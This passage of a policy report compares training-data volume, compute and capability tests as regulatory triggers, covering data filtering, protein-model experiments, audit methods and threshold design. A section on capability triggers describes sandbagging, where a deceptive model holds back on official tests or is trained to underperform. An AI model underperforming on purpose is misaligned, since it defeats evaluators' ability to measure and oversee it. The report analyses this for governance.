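Filtering training data limits what a model retains, but the model can still use information in a document it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and tested models on them with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. A model connected to a search engine could get missing information in the same way, without any increase in its training data.

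This matters less if a person could easily find the information without the model, and more if the model can explain or combine what it finds better than the user could. O'Brien argues on the forum LessWrong that filtering alone isn't enough for models whose weights anyone can download. He thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time but will stop working as capabilities improve.

Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on behaviour. *Deep Ignorance* contrasts its results with earlier attempts to filter out toxic text, which sometimes made models easier to manipulate into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on precise knowledge. *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge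 than for narrower behaviours.

Researchers disagree about whether less knowledge always makes a model safer. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) reports that models refuse dangerous questions more precisely when they retain more knowledge of the hazardous subject, because harmful and harmless questions share much of their vocabulary. Rathi and Radford found that their models with placeholders learned to refuse medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more questions on other subjects. The two results may be compatible, because a model only needs to recognise unfamiliar material to refuse a whole subject, but needs some understanding of both safe and dangerous virology to tell them apart.

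*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* takes a favourable view of choosing pre-training data for safety, but calls the experiments expensive and error-prone. In Anthropic's work, for example, Chen and colleagues built classifiers, and the one that scored best on artificial test documents made results slightly worse when they added it as a second stage to the filter for real training data.

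### Biological sequence models

Executive Order 14110, since revoked, set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on DNA or protein sequences. No other government rule has set a lower threshold for a particular kind of data. If scale predicts danger for any models, it might do so for these, because they have a narrow purpose and similar training data.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) provides an unusually well-controlled test of data volume. The researchers trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the design of ESM-2, a widely used model family. Every model processed about 315 billion tokens, but some trained on the full dataset and others on versions without various groups of viral proteins. The researchers then had each model predict how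 mutations affect a protein and scored how closely its ranking of mutations matched laboratory results, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Training data | Gain on viral proteins, smallest to largest model | Gain on other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | +0.196 | +0.232 |
| Viral proteins removed | +0.071 | +0.231 |

The token count was the same in all four cells, so it explains none of these differences. The larger model did better on both kinds of protein, but without viral data the gain on viral proteins was only about a third as large. The removed sequences made up 0.9% of the dataset.

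Removing a small, relevant part of the data caused most of the increase in prediction error on viral proteins. In models with 650 million parameters, the narrowest filter removed 0.11% of the sequences and the broadest removed 4.8%, about 42 times as many. But the increase in error was only 1.6 times as large with the broadest filter as with the narrowest.

The evidence is limited because Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and dataset, and a single virus family accounted for most of the effect. The loss was also easy to reverse. Even for the largest model, they restored performance with at most 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, about 0.4% of the compute used to train it, which a regulator tracking the total would hardly notice.

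None of these models came near the order's threshold. For the largest, the usual formula gives

6 × 3 × 10^9 × 3.15 × 10^11 ≈ 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP,

or about 6% of 10^23. The original ESM-2 models trained for 500,000 steps instead of 150,000. With the same batch size, that would bring a model with 3 billion parameters to about 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP, still only a fifth of the threshold. To reach 10^23, it would have to process about 5.6 trillion tokens.

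A general token threshold would fit these models even worse. Their 315 billion tokens are about 2% of 15 trillion, and the units aren't comparable, since a protein token here is a single amino acid and a text token is often a whole word. The dataset contains fewer than 50 million sequences, each cut to at most 1,024 tokens, so it has at most about 51 billion unique tokens, which is no more than a sixth of the 315 billion processed.

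These experiments don't show whether models below 10^23 are dangerous. Maiwald and colleagues stress that they measured ability with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm, and that no benchmark yet connects the two for this class of model. Without one, it is hard to say whether the 10^23 threshold was too high, too low or about right.

Small models may still be dangerous. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that a narrow focus on advanced general models could overlook smaller, specialized tools that may pose significant harms. Compute figures and token counts also do not show what the training data contains, which developers of biological models seem to take seriously. Maiwald and colleagues note that the developers of the genome model Evo 2 and the open version of the protein model ESM3 left certain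 viral data out of training.

### Hacking and autonomous work

The filtering results apply only partly to cybersecurity. Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity papers among their specialist subjects, and models that hadn't trained on such papers predicted them less well. But the researchers measured only prediction, so the result doesn't show that the models would be worse at breaking into a computer.

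Hacking is harder to isolate than virology because it draws on ordinary programming. A model learns how software works from the same code whether it later repairs flaws or exploits them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes its work with Roland and colleagues, acknowledges that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

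It doesn't follow that total data is a good measure of hacking ability. A count of pre-training tokens barely reflects the gains from post-training described earlier, such as those of *Absolute Zero* and DeepSeek-R1. Those gains weren't measured on hacking tests, but they involved abilities that a hacker needs, such as writing code and working through a long problem.

Computation at the time of use matters as well, especially where a computer can check the result. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of finding a working attack on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

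1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%.

The program can test each attack and discard the failures, so a user with a large computing budget gets a much more dangerous tool from the same model. Real attempts are rarely independent, which would lower the figure. Repeated attempts help less in biology, where checking an answer may take weeks in a laboratory.

Small changes in reliability have large effects on autonomous work. A model that completes each step correctly 99% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, finishes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it finishes about 90% of the time. Reinforcement learning could produce such a change by making correct actions more likely, and so could software that lets the model detect and correct its mistakes. A pre-training token count would reflect neither, and a count that included text from reinforcement learning would reflect some of the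 extra training but not the better software or longer running time.

### Which dangers could a count help to find?

A token count is most useful for predicting hazardous knowledge in general-purpose models. Many trillions of tokens of unfiltered web text probably include a good deal about dangerous subjects, so a high count is a fair reason to test the model. The count cannot replace the test, because a model trained on the same amount of filtered text may have much less of this knowledge.

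For hacking and autonomy, a high token count suggests at most that a model has a broad base for later training to build on. Two models with that base can differ widely in what they can do, and the same model can become more dangerous after release if users give it better tools or more time to work on a task. A regulator would have to repeat the tests as those conditions change, even though the token count stays the same.

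A low token count is least reassuring for biological sequence models. If a 15-trillion-token threshold were the only filter, every model in Maiwald and colleagues' study would go untested, regardless of the viral data it was trained on. A regulator concerned about such models would do better to base the decision on the kind of sequences in the training data, not on the total amount.

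## Can a declared data volume be checked, or kept artificially low?

A regulator could probably catch a developer that reported only a tenth of its true token count, but not one that left out a fifth. The developer holds nearly all the evidence about its dataset, whereas cloud companies often keep their own records of compute. A developer can also lower its count honestly, through changes that maintain or improve the model's capabilities.

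### Records inside the company

The easiest evidence to request is a dataset manifest, which lists each source of training data and its size, and a training log, which records what the model processed and when. The company Gensyn published both for OPEN-1B, a small language model. The manifest in *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists 450.5 billion tokens from four sources, but the model processed only 400 billion, so the manifest alone would overstate the count by about 13%. If a developer repeats its data, a manifest understates the count.

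The log lets an auditor check the total by arithmetic. Training proceeds in steps, and Gensyn changed the number of tokens per step twice:

| Stage | Tokens processed | Tokens per step | Implied steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 4 billion | 3,145,728 | 1,272 |
| Main | 356 billion | 4,718,592 | 75,446 |
| Late | 40 billion | 9,437,184 | 4,239 |

The implied steps add up to 80,957, the number Gensyn reports. The speed of the run gives a second check, since 169,400 tokens per second for 27.8 days comes to about 407 billion tokens.

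The European Commission can demand information from developers, evaluate their models and fine them. Erben and colleagues recommend that a developer include the dataset's size in its evidence when it notifies the Commission that a model will cross the compute threshold. They warn that checking a company's figures against each other cannot fully rule out fraud.

Employees may reveal what the documents leave out, and the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches. Baker, Kulp and colleagues note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need little new technology. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Hiding a false total for a large run would probably require silence from both the engineers who prepared the data and those who ran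 the training.

### Working back from compute

The formula C ≈ 6 × P × D also works in reverse:

D ≈ C ÷ (6 × P)

Suppose a developer reports 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with 40 billion active parameters. The model should have processed

3.6 × 10^24 ÷ (6 × 40 × 10^9) = 15 trillion tokens.

The EU accepts compute estimates with an error of up to 30%. If the parameter count is exact, a token count calculated from such an estimate can have the same percentage error, so a calculated 15 trillion tokens could mean a true count anywhere from 10.5 to 19.5 trillion. Under a 15-trillion-token rule, the calculation would show whether a model was over the threshold only if the result was below about 11.5 trillion or above about 21.4 trillion. Seven of the 13 models compared earlier, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, have counts between those two figures.

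The check is useless if the developer calculated its compute from the token count, as the Commission allows, because dividing by 6P then returns the same token count. The compute figure must instead be calculated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation (the share of peak speed they achieved).

Utilisation is hard for an outsider to know. Gensyn trained OPEN-1B on 48 Nvidia H100 chips for 27.8 days. In its worked examples, the Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for this chip and a utilisation of 50%. An auditor using those assumptions would estimate that OPEN-1B was trained with 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP on 5.9 trillion tokens, almost 15 times the true number of tokens, because Gensyn's unusual software ran the chips at only about 5% of peak speed. The error would be far smaller for most runs. Erben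 and colleagues say that hardware-based and parameter-based estimates can differ by up to a factor of two, and they would treat a more than tenfold gap as evidence of non-compliance.

The regulator must also subtract any compute that was not used for training on tokens. In the earlier synthetic-data example, a model with 50 billion parameters had an official total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, most of it for generating text. Using the full total would suggest 37 trillion training tokens instead of 10 trillion. For Qwen3-235B, using the wrong parameter count would cause an error in the other direction. Dividing by all 235 billion parameters, instead of the 22 billion active ones, would give an estimate of 3.4 trillion tokens instead of 36 trillion.

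### Independent records of compute

Cloud companies track customers' chip use for billing and performance monitoring. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators compare these records with what developers report. The number of chips a customer rented and the length of the rental set an upper limit on the size of a training run. The records are less independent when the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company, as at Google. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would also need help from other governments.

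A cloud company has no comparable reason to count the tokens in a customer's pre-training run. Datasets are also physically small, which is one reason Baker and colleagues prefer to track compute. Fifteen trillion tokens of text take up about 67 terabytes, which fits on 34 ordinary two-terabyte drives. Those drives would cost about $3,000 at the 2024 price Baker and colleagues cite. A frontier training run is much harder to overlook because it occupies thousands of specialised chips for months.

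### Rerunning parts of the training

An auditor with full access could test whether the declared data really produced the model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a method called proof-of-training-data, which they intended to cover the amount of data as well as the kind:

1. The developer computes a hash of the whole dataset, which changes if any of the data changes. The hash determines the model's random starting parameters and the order of the data, which makes it very hard to fit a different dataset to the same model afterwards.
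2. During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. It gives these to the auditor with the data and code.
3. The auditor tests a sample of the data on the checkpoints. A model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, so a checkpoint that shows no such effect is suspicious.
4. The auditor reruns some stretches of training and compares the results with the developer's checkpoints.

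The new tests use about 1.3% of the original training compute when the auditor samples 1% of the data, not counting the reruns. They work best against a developer who claims too much data, but a token threshold gives developers a reason to claim too little. Step 3 can't detect text that the auditor has never seen, but reruns can. In one experiment, they exposed a stretch of training with 5% extra data from a different source. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that modest additions in a few places could escape notice. That is a serious weakness when looking for one copyrighted book, but it hardly matters when checking a total of many trillions of tokens, unless the model is close to the threshold.

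The number of steps an auditor needs to rerun does not grow with the length of training. Suppose 5% of the steps in a log are false, and rerunning a false step always exposes it. The chance of finding at least one false step in a random sample of 60 is 1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%, whether the run had 80,000 steps or a million. Rerunning each step also takes little compute. If a model with 100 billion active parameters processes 50 million tokens per step, one step takes 3 × 10^19 FLOP, which is a little over a day on a single A100 chip at full speed.

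Reruns are harder to interpret than this suggests, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them. Gensyn solved this for OPEN-1B by fixing the order of every calculation, so that anyone can rerun a step on different hardware and get exactly the same result. Donaghy and colleagues estimate that this takes about five times the resources of ordinary training. The whole OPEN-1B run used only about 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.04% of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Exact repetition on the developer's own type of chip may take fewer resources, and Baker and colleagues note that Google DeepMind trained the first Gemini models on fully deterministic infrastructure.

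Cryptography could in principle remove the need to trust an auditor with the data. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, use one to prove how well a secret model predicts text that the auditor chooses, but this does not show how much data the model was trained on. Proving the training itself is far slower. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system that took about 15 minutes per step for a small image-recognition network. Even at that speed, proving the 80,957 training steps of OPEN-1B would take 2.3 years.

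### Estimating the amount from a finished model

No published method can recover the total number of pre-training tokens from a finished model, although training does leave traces. In *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) examined the numbers that represent each token inside four open models. The more often a token appears in training, the further its numbers move from their starting values, up to a point. In all four models, the numbers for thirteen single-byte tokens that can never occur in valid text had not moved at all.

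The method estimates a token's relative frequency in the training data, to within a factor of four for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. Zhang and colleagues need the total token count from the developer to convert this into a number of occurrences, and Alibaba has not disclosed that count for Qwen3.8.

Dataset size has been easier to estimate for fine-tuning than for pre-training. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) reports more than 90% accuracy in telling whether an image generator had been fine-tuned on 1, 50, 100, 500 or 1,000 images. Pre-training datasets are billions of times larger. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) measures how many bits of a dataset a model retains, but a model's capacity is limited, so this figure stops rising once the dataset is large enough.

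Other methods test for particular content. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests for whether a developer trained on given documents or collections, such as copyrighted books. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) search public text for documents that could have produced a fine-tuned model. Neither approach measures the total volume of training data, but the first could show that a manifest omits a large, well-known collection.

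| Method | What it can show | Access needed | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | The declared data probably produced the model | Data, code and checkpoints | 1 billion parameters |
| Donaghy and colleagues | A rerun step matches the log exactly | Data, code, checkpoints and special training software | 1.6 billion parameters |
| Liang and colleagues | The model's score on chosen text | A cryptographic commitment to the weights | 13 billion parameters, main operations only |
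| Zhang and colleagues | Roughly how common a token was | Part of the weights | Open models, including one with 27 billion parameters |

Only the two methods that rerun training can check a total, and nobody has demonstrated either of them at frontier scale.

### Trade secrets, copyright and personal data

Rerunning training exposes a developer's data, code and parameters, which are among its most valuable secrets. The Commission must keep what it obtains confidential, but this duty does not prevent theft. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer give the auditor only hashes, and load the full data and weights onto a secure computing cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection. Baker and colleagues describe similar clusters that release only a small result, such as "pass" or "fail". A token count suits this arrangement because the regulator needs only a number and confirmation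 that the samples matched.

The same cluster could limit the handling of copyrighted books or medical records, because the regulator would not need its own copy. Storing the data for an audit is still a risk, and Baker and colleagues note that it may conflict with data protection rules. They suggest encrypting the data, keeping it only briefly, or keeping only a random sample that the auditor selects from hashes. The last two options make reruns harder, because an auditor can't repeat a step after the developer has deleted its data.

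### Lower counts without weaker models

Many changes that lower a token count are ordinary good engineering. Developers were already removing duplicates, filtering out poor or dangerous text and adopting tokenizers that fit more text into each token before anyone proposed a token threshold, and a regulator should want them to continue. A developer evades the threshold by reporting a false count or by making a change that would be pointless without the rule. Outsiders can find it hard to distinguish such a change from ordinary engineering, since a more efficient tokenizer lowers the count whatever the motive. A careful definition of the count removes some of the incentive to lower it, but not the incentive to use fewer, better documents.

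A data cap could also push developers towards larger models. Suppose a law covers models trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, and a developer plans to train one with 50 billion parameters on 20 trillion. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives these predictions for the plan and three alternatives:

| Option | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 50 billion | 20 trillion | 6.0 × 10^24 | 1.936 |
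| Same compute, 15 trillion tokens | 67 billion | 15 trillion | 6.0 × 10^24 | 1.931 |
| Same compute, 20 tokens per parameter | 224 billion | 4.5 trillion | 6.0 × 10^24 | 1.920 |
| Same loss, least compute | 148 billion | 3.0 trillion | 2.6 × 10^24 | 1.936 |

The 67-billion-parameter model would fall outside the law and predict text slightly better than the original. Its main drawback would be a running cost about a third higher. These token counts are outside the range of the experiments behind the formula, so the small differences in loss are uncertain. But the original plan has 400 tokens per parameter, and at that ratio a developer loses little by training a larger model on less data.

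Compute is harder to keep artificially low. The developer could cut compute by more than half without raising the predicted loss, if it accepted a model that costs three times as much to run. Any cut below 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP would make the model worse, whereas the developer could go below 3 trillion tokens by continuing to replace data with parameters. A developer already near 20 tokens per parameter has almost no room to cut compute. Better training methods and distillation can still lower compute without lowering capability, so a compute threshold has the same weakness to a lesser degree.

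Leaving synthetic tokens out of the cap would encourage developers to use more of them. If the cap covers all training tokens, developers benefit from making each one more useful, for instance by generating many worked solutions and keeping the best. This could improve a model's mathematics and programming, but a smaller, more selective dataset may leave it with less general knowledge.

How hard developers try to stay below the threshold would depend on what rules apply above it. Few would redesign a model and pay more to run it just to avoid some tests, but many might do so to avoid limits on its release.

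## How does data volume compare with compute and capability triggers?

Heim and Koessler give training compute and training data the same "medium" correlation with risk, but they prefer compute as a trigger because it is easier to measure, harder to circumvent, easier for outsiders to check and more closely related to cost. Most of the later evidence supports that preference. Capability tests measure risk more directly than either compute or data, but nobody can run them before a model exists, and a developer can make a model fail them on purpose.

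### Heim and Koessler's ranking

Their paper compares 11 possible metrics in what it calls a "first-pass ranking". These are the ratings for data, compute and capability evaluations:

| Feature | Amount and quality of training data | Training compute | Capability evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with risk | Medium | Medium | Medium to high |
| Ease of measurement | Medium | High | Medium |
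| Difficulty of circumvention | Medium to high | High | Low to medium |
| Available before training | Yes | Yes | No |
| External verification | Medium to high | High | Medium |
| Correlation with cost | Medium to high | High | Medium to high |

The authors based the ratings on their own judgement and say that many of the underlying points need empirical work. Heim also co-wrote the 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), in which Erben and colleagues call compute the best available proxy for capabilities before release. The two works are therefore not independent support for compute.

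The data column combines quantity and quality, which a regulator would have to separate. Anyone with the training records can count tokens once the law defines them, but Heim and Koessler note that data quality has no objective or standardized measure. A token count alone would probably deserve a better rating than "medium" for ease of measurement and a worse one for correlation with risk.

Heim and Koessler also rate each metric assuming the others stay fixed. With model size fixed, more data makes a model more capable, as successive Llama generations showed. But a regulator has to compare models of very different sizes. Among the 13 models tested earlier, neither tokens nor compute correlated clearly with general capability.

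The cost rating for data looks too generous. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, the chip time would cost about $91,000 for Qwen3-0.6B and about $27 million for Llama 3.1 405B. But Qwen3-0.6B trained on more than twice as many tokens, so a threshold set between the two token counts would cover only the cheaper model and put the burden on the wrong developer.

Data volume may have a slight timing advantage over compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers know the amount of training data one to three months before a run begins, when their compute estimates are still quite uncertain. Developers have a reliable compute figure only a few days to two weeks before the start. A rule based on training tokens could therefore give a regulator several weeks' more notice, provided the developer didn't change its plans.

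### Small models that beat large ones

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to support a fixed threshold. Its evidence includes small models that outperform much larger ones. For example, Llama 3 8B easily beats Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM-176B with 4.5% of its parameters.

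Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) makes much the same case to policymakers. Cohere develops language models. Hooker led its research lab, so the two works aren't independent of each other either.

In Hooker's Falcon example, token count ranks the two models correctly, while compute ranks the weaker one, Falcon 180B, higher. Falcon 180B trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, using about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Llama 3 8B used about a fifth of that compute but more than four times as many tokens.

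This advantage depends on how models improve. Between 2022 and 2024, developers improved small models partly by training them on far more text, which a token count measures directly. But a token count doesn't distinguish large models from small ones trained on the same text, which is now a common practice. Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-32B have the same token count, while compute separates them because the larger model used about 53 times as much. For models released in the same year, Hooker's criticism therefore applies more strongly to data than to compute.

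Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece written when GPT-4 was a current model, replies that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. That was a good argument at the time, but it is harder to check now because the leading companies no longer publish their compute figures. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the 13 models tested earlier, is a counterexample.

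Erben and colleagues accept part of Hooker's criticism. They write that the correlation between pre-training compute and capabilities has weakened, and that compute does not reliably predict performance on individual tasks. They reply that the AI Act lets the Commission designate models that fall below the threshold. The Act therefore need not depend on compute alone, but the Commission would have to find these models and make a case for each one.

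### Better data and better methods

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based rules is improving efficiency, which lets developers reach the same capability with less compute.

Training compute is roughly six times parameters times tokens, so the effect of an improvement in data quality on a token threshold depends on how the developer uses it. For example, better filtering might let a developer train a 50-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion, with no loss of ability.

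| Choice | Parameters | Tokens | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 50 billion | 20 trillion | 6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Keep the model size and save the money | 50 billion | 10 trillion | 3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Use the saving for a larger model | 100 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10^24 FLOP |

If the developer saves the money, compute and token count both fall by half. If it trains a larger model instead, compute returns to its original level while the token count stays at half, even though the model is probably better. Erben and colleagues report that the industry has tended to put efficiency gains into larger models. In that case, better data would distort a token count more than a compute figure.

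Regulators can't solve this simply by lowering the threshold. Heim and Koessler note that lowering a compute threshold would keep it matched to a given level of capability but bring in more startups and academic groups. Raising it would spare them but let more capable models through. The tradeoff is worse for a token threshold, because lowering it would also bring in very small models that cost little to train.

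Post-training could weaken both measures further. Erben and colleagues describe a scenario in which companies keep improving old base models with post-training that uses little compute, so capabilities rise while total compute barely changes. They say this would make compute thresholds ineffective, but in 2025 they saw no sign of it happening. They note, however, that DeepSeek spent roughly 20% of R1's compute on post-training, far above the 1% that was once typical of fine-tuning. A count of pre-training tokens leaves out this stage, which a compute total includes.

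### Reasoning at the time of use

Training figures leave out the computation a model uses after release. This computation can make the model much more capable, as the example of repeated hacking attempts showed. As an illustration, *Beyond Training* suggests that if a model that answers directly needs 10^26 FLOP of training to gain an ability, one that reasons longer or samples repeatedly might need only 10^24.

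*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this threatens the whole approach of using training-compute thresholds. But it adds that performance plateaus unless researchers find ways to use the extra computation, so a model at GPT-4's level might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase.

Counting computation at the time of use toward the threshold would be difficult because the total would depend on the user as well as the model. The same model could be below the threshold when it answers a short question and above it when it works on a problem for a week. As a possible compromise, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests keeping the threshold of 10^26 FLOP for pre-training and also covering some systems above a lower threshold.

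Erben and colleagues reply that customers and other companies apply these techniques after the developer has finished, so the techniques fall outside a rule for model developers. Where developers use them during training, as in AlphaGo Zero, the extra computation should count. This settles who must count the computation, but it does not make the released model any less capable.

The criticism applies equally to data volume, because a model can make ten thousand attempts at a problem without increasing its training compute or the number of tokens it was trained on.

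### More models above a fixed line

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed fixed compute thresholds. About 30 models were above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025. The median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165, with a range of 103 to 306, and 81 models are expected to be above 10^26 FLOP. The number added each year also grows, which could strain regulators and burden developers whose models are no longer near the frontier.

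Such forecasts are very uncertain. Erben and colleagues' estimates of the number above 10^25, for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, range from 25 to 2,007.

One proposal is to use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, rather than models that reach a fixed level of capability. A regulator could set the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run, or review it twice a year. Training compute is growing four- to fivefold a year, so a threshold would need to roughly double every six months to cover a similar number of models. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold tied to the largest run would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

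A relative threshold also answers Hooker's objection that nobody has justified 10^25 or 10^26, because the regulator would set the number according to how many models it can examine. The threshold still works if every developer needs half as much compute, because the ranking of models stays the same, but it fails when efficiency gains are uneven. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, and none of the 13 models tested earlier would exceed it, including the five that scored above 140.

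Developers also couldn't be sure where the threshold would be when they finished training, and Erben and colleagues warn that a leading company could try to move it by choosing what to disclose. For now, they recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP, as Microsoft also wanted. This would reduce the number of assessments, but the EU would rely more on designating capable models individually.

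This criticism applies more strongly to data volume. A 15-trillion-token threshold would already cover nine of the 13 models, while the EU's compute threshold covers one. Much smaller models would also cross it, because training on that much text costs little if the model is small enough.

A relative token threshold, such as one covering the ten models with the most training data, would have trouble with ties. Alibaba trained at least seven Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens each, so that one family could take up most of the ten places, and its smallest member would rank as high as its largest. A regulator could count each family once, but would then need another measure, such as model size, to choose which member to test.

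*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) considers cost and compute thresholds perhaps the only tenable proxies until governments can evaluate models well. It also argues that covering too many models does little harm if companies only have to register them, because some companies do extra paperwork and the government learns more about the industry. The same argument could support a token threshold that led only to registration. But every additional registration takes up staff time, and a list full of small models would make the important ones harder to find.

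### What a training total leaves out

Cohere compares judging AI risk by compute to judging electrical danger by wattage. The same wattage can be safe in a refrigerator and deadly in a loose live wire. Likewise, a model that searches historical records poses different risks from a similar one that summarizes hospital notes. Compute also does not show whether the training data contained hate speech or sensitive security information, or whether the developer trained the model to behave safely.

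*Deep Ignorance* and the protein experiments described earlier show how much the content of training data can change while the token count stays the same, so data volume is less suited to the point about training data than it might seem.

Cohere also warns that developers could keep the share of biological sequence data low enough to avoid the stricter threshold in Executive Order 14110, which applied only to models trained primarily on such data. Any rule based on how much of a particular kind of data a developer uses would create a similar incentive.

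Cohere is also concerned about multilingual models, which tend to need more compute for each additional language, so a single compute threshold may burden their developers more than others. A token threshold would add to this burden because many languages need more tokens than English for the same content.

### Capability triggers

A capability trigger would apply once tests showed that a model could do certain things, such as help make a weapon. It would avoid the main weakness of data and compute triggers, because two models with the same token count or compute could face different duties if only one of them had that ability.

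Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use capability thresholds in their frameworks to choose safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) contrasts these with the compute thresholds in the EU and US rules. It criticizes both approaches for barely addressing who may obtain a capability, and proposes using the same evaluations to decide who gets access.

Even good capability tests measure only part of the risk. Heim and Koessler point out that harm also depends on who wants to cause it, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well society can cope. They worry that detailed test results could give a false impression of completeness.

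Capability tests are also hard to run well. A model may fail a test because it lacks an ability, or only because the testers didn't bring it out. Two projects described earlier measured the same Qwen model at 26.7% and 16.5% on the same maths competition, before either had trained it further. A 20% threshold would have covered the model in only one of the two tests. Token counts also vary with the tokenizer, but a law can specify a tokenizer more easily than the best way to question a model.

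Deliberate underperformance, or "sandbagging", is a more serious problem. A company could train a model to do badly on the official tests, or a deceptive model could hold back on its own. Erben and colleagues also point out that the model a company submits may differ from the one it releases. A developer can also lower a token count without lowering the risk, but it has to change the training to do so, while sandbagging can leave the model's real abilities intact.

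Capability tests come too late to trigger some duties, such as protecting a model from theft throughout training. Before training begins, a developer can calculate the planned tokens and compute, but it can only forecast the model's capabilities. It can test them once the model is partly trained.

Heim and Koessler made these judgements in 2024, when the field of dangerous-capability evaluations was about a year old. Some of the difficulties should diminish as testers gain experience, but the timing problem will remain.

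### A benchmark score for the AI Act

In another study for the JRC, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) developed a capability measure for the EU. It combines scores on several benchmarks, such as MMLU-Pro and tests of difficult science questions, competition maths and programming. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, weights the scores so that the combined score captures as much of the variation between models as possible. The regulator would choose a reference model, and any model that reached the threshold based on it would count as having high-impact capabilities.

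In a simplified version, suppose the weights are 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and a model scores 80, 70, 90 and 95. Its combined score is

0.3 × 80 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.2 × 90 + 0.2 × 95 = 82.

If the reference model scores 80, the new model is covered. A developer could avoid coverage by making the new model lose 10 points on each of the two most heavily weighted tests, which would lower its score to 76. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore include measures against deliberate underperformance. They also propose that experts oversee the choice of benchmarks and update the method every six months. Regular updates matter because a benchmark no longer distinguishes between leading models once they all score near 100%.

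The score measures general ability, so it would not distinguish a model with detailed knowledge of viruses from an equally capable one without it. The regulator would still need tests for particular dangers. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and a benchmark score measures how a model compares with them much more directly than token or FLOP counts do.

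### Defining the frontier by capability

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum's similar definition covers a model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes systems because the tools around a model can make it more capable, and it gives pre-training compute as an example of how a proxy can fail.

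Epoch AI's index gives a rough idea of which models a one-year definition would cover. The highest score in the May 2026 data was 158.2, and the top score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so the cut-off would be around 144. The leading models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI would all qualify. Four of the 13 models with published token counts would also qualify: Kimi K2.5, Qwen3-235B Thinking, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.7. All four used less than 6 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU's threshold. GLM-4.7 would qualify by only 0.4 points, which is less than the likely error in the index.

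These four trained on between 15.5 and 36 trillion tokens. Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Maverick have token counts in the same range but fall far below the cut-off, so a token threshold could not replace the capability definition for this group.

With a moving cut-off, a model released today would leave the category as others overtook it, even though its capabilities had not changed. That suits a regulator who wants to study new abilities as they appear, but a fixed level of dangerous capability would be better for controlling a specific danger.

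### Spending and number of users

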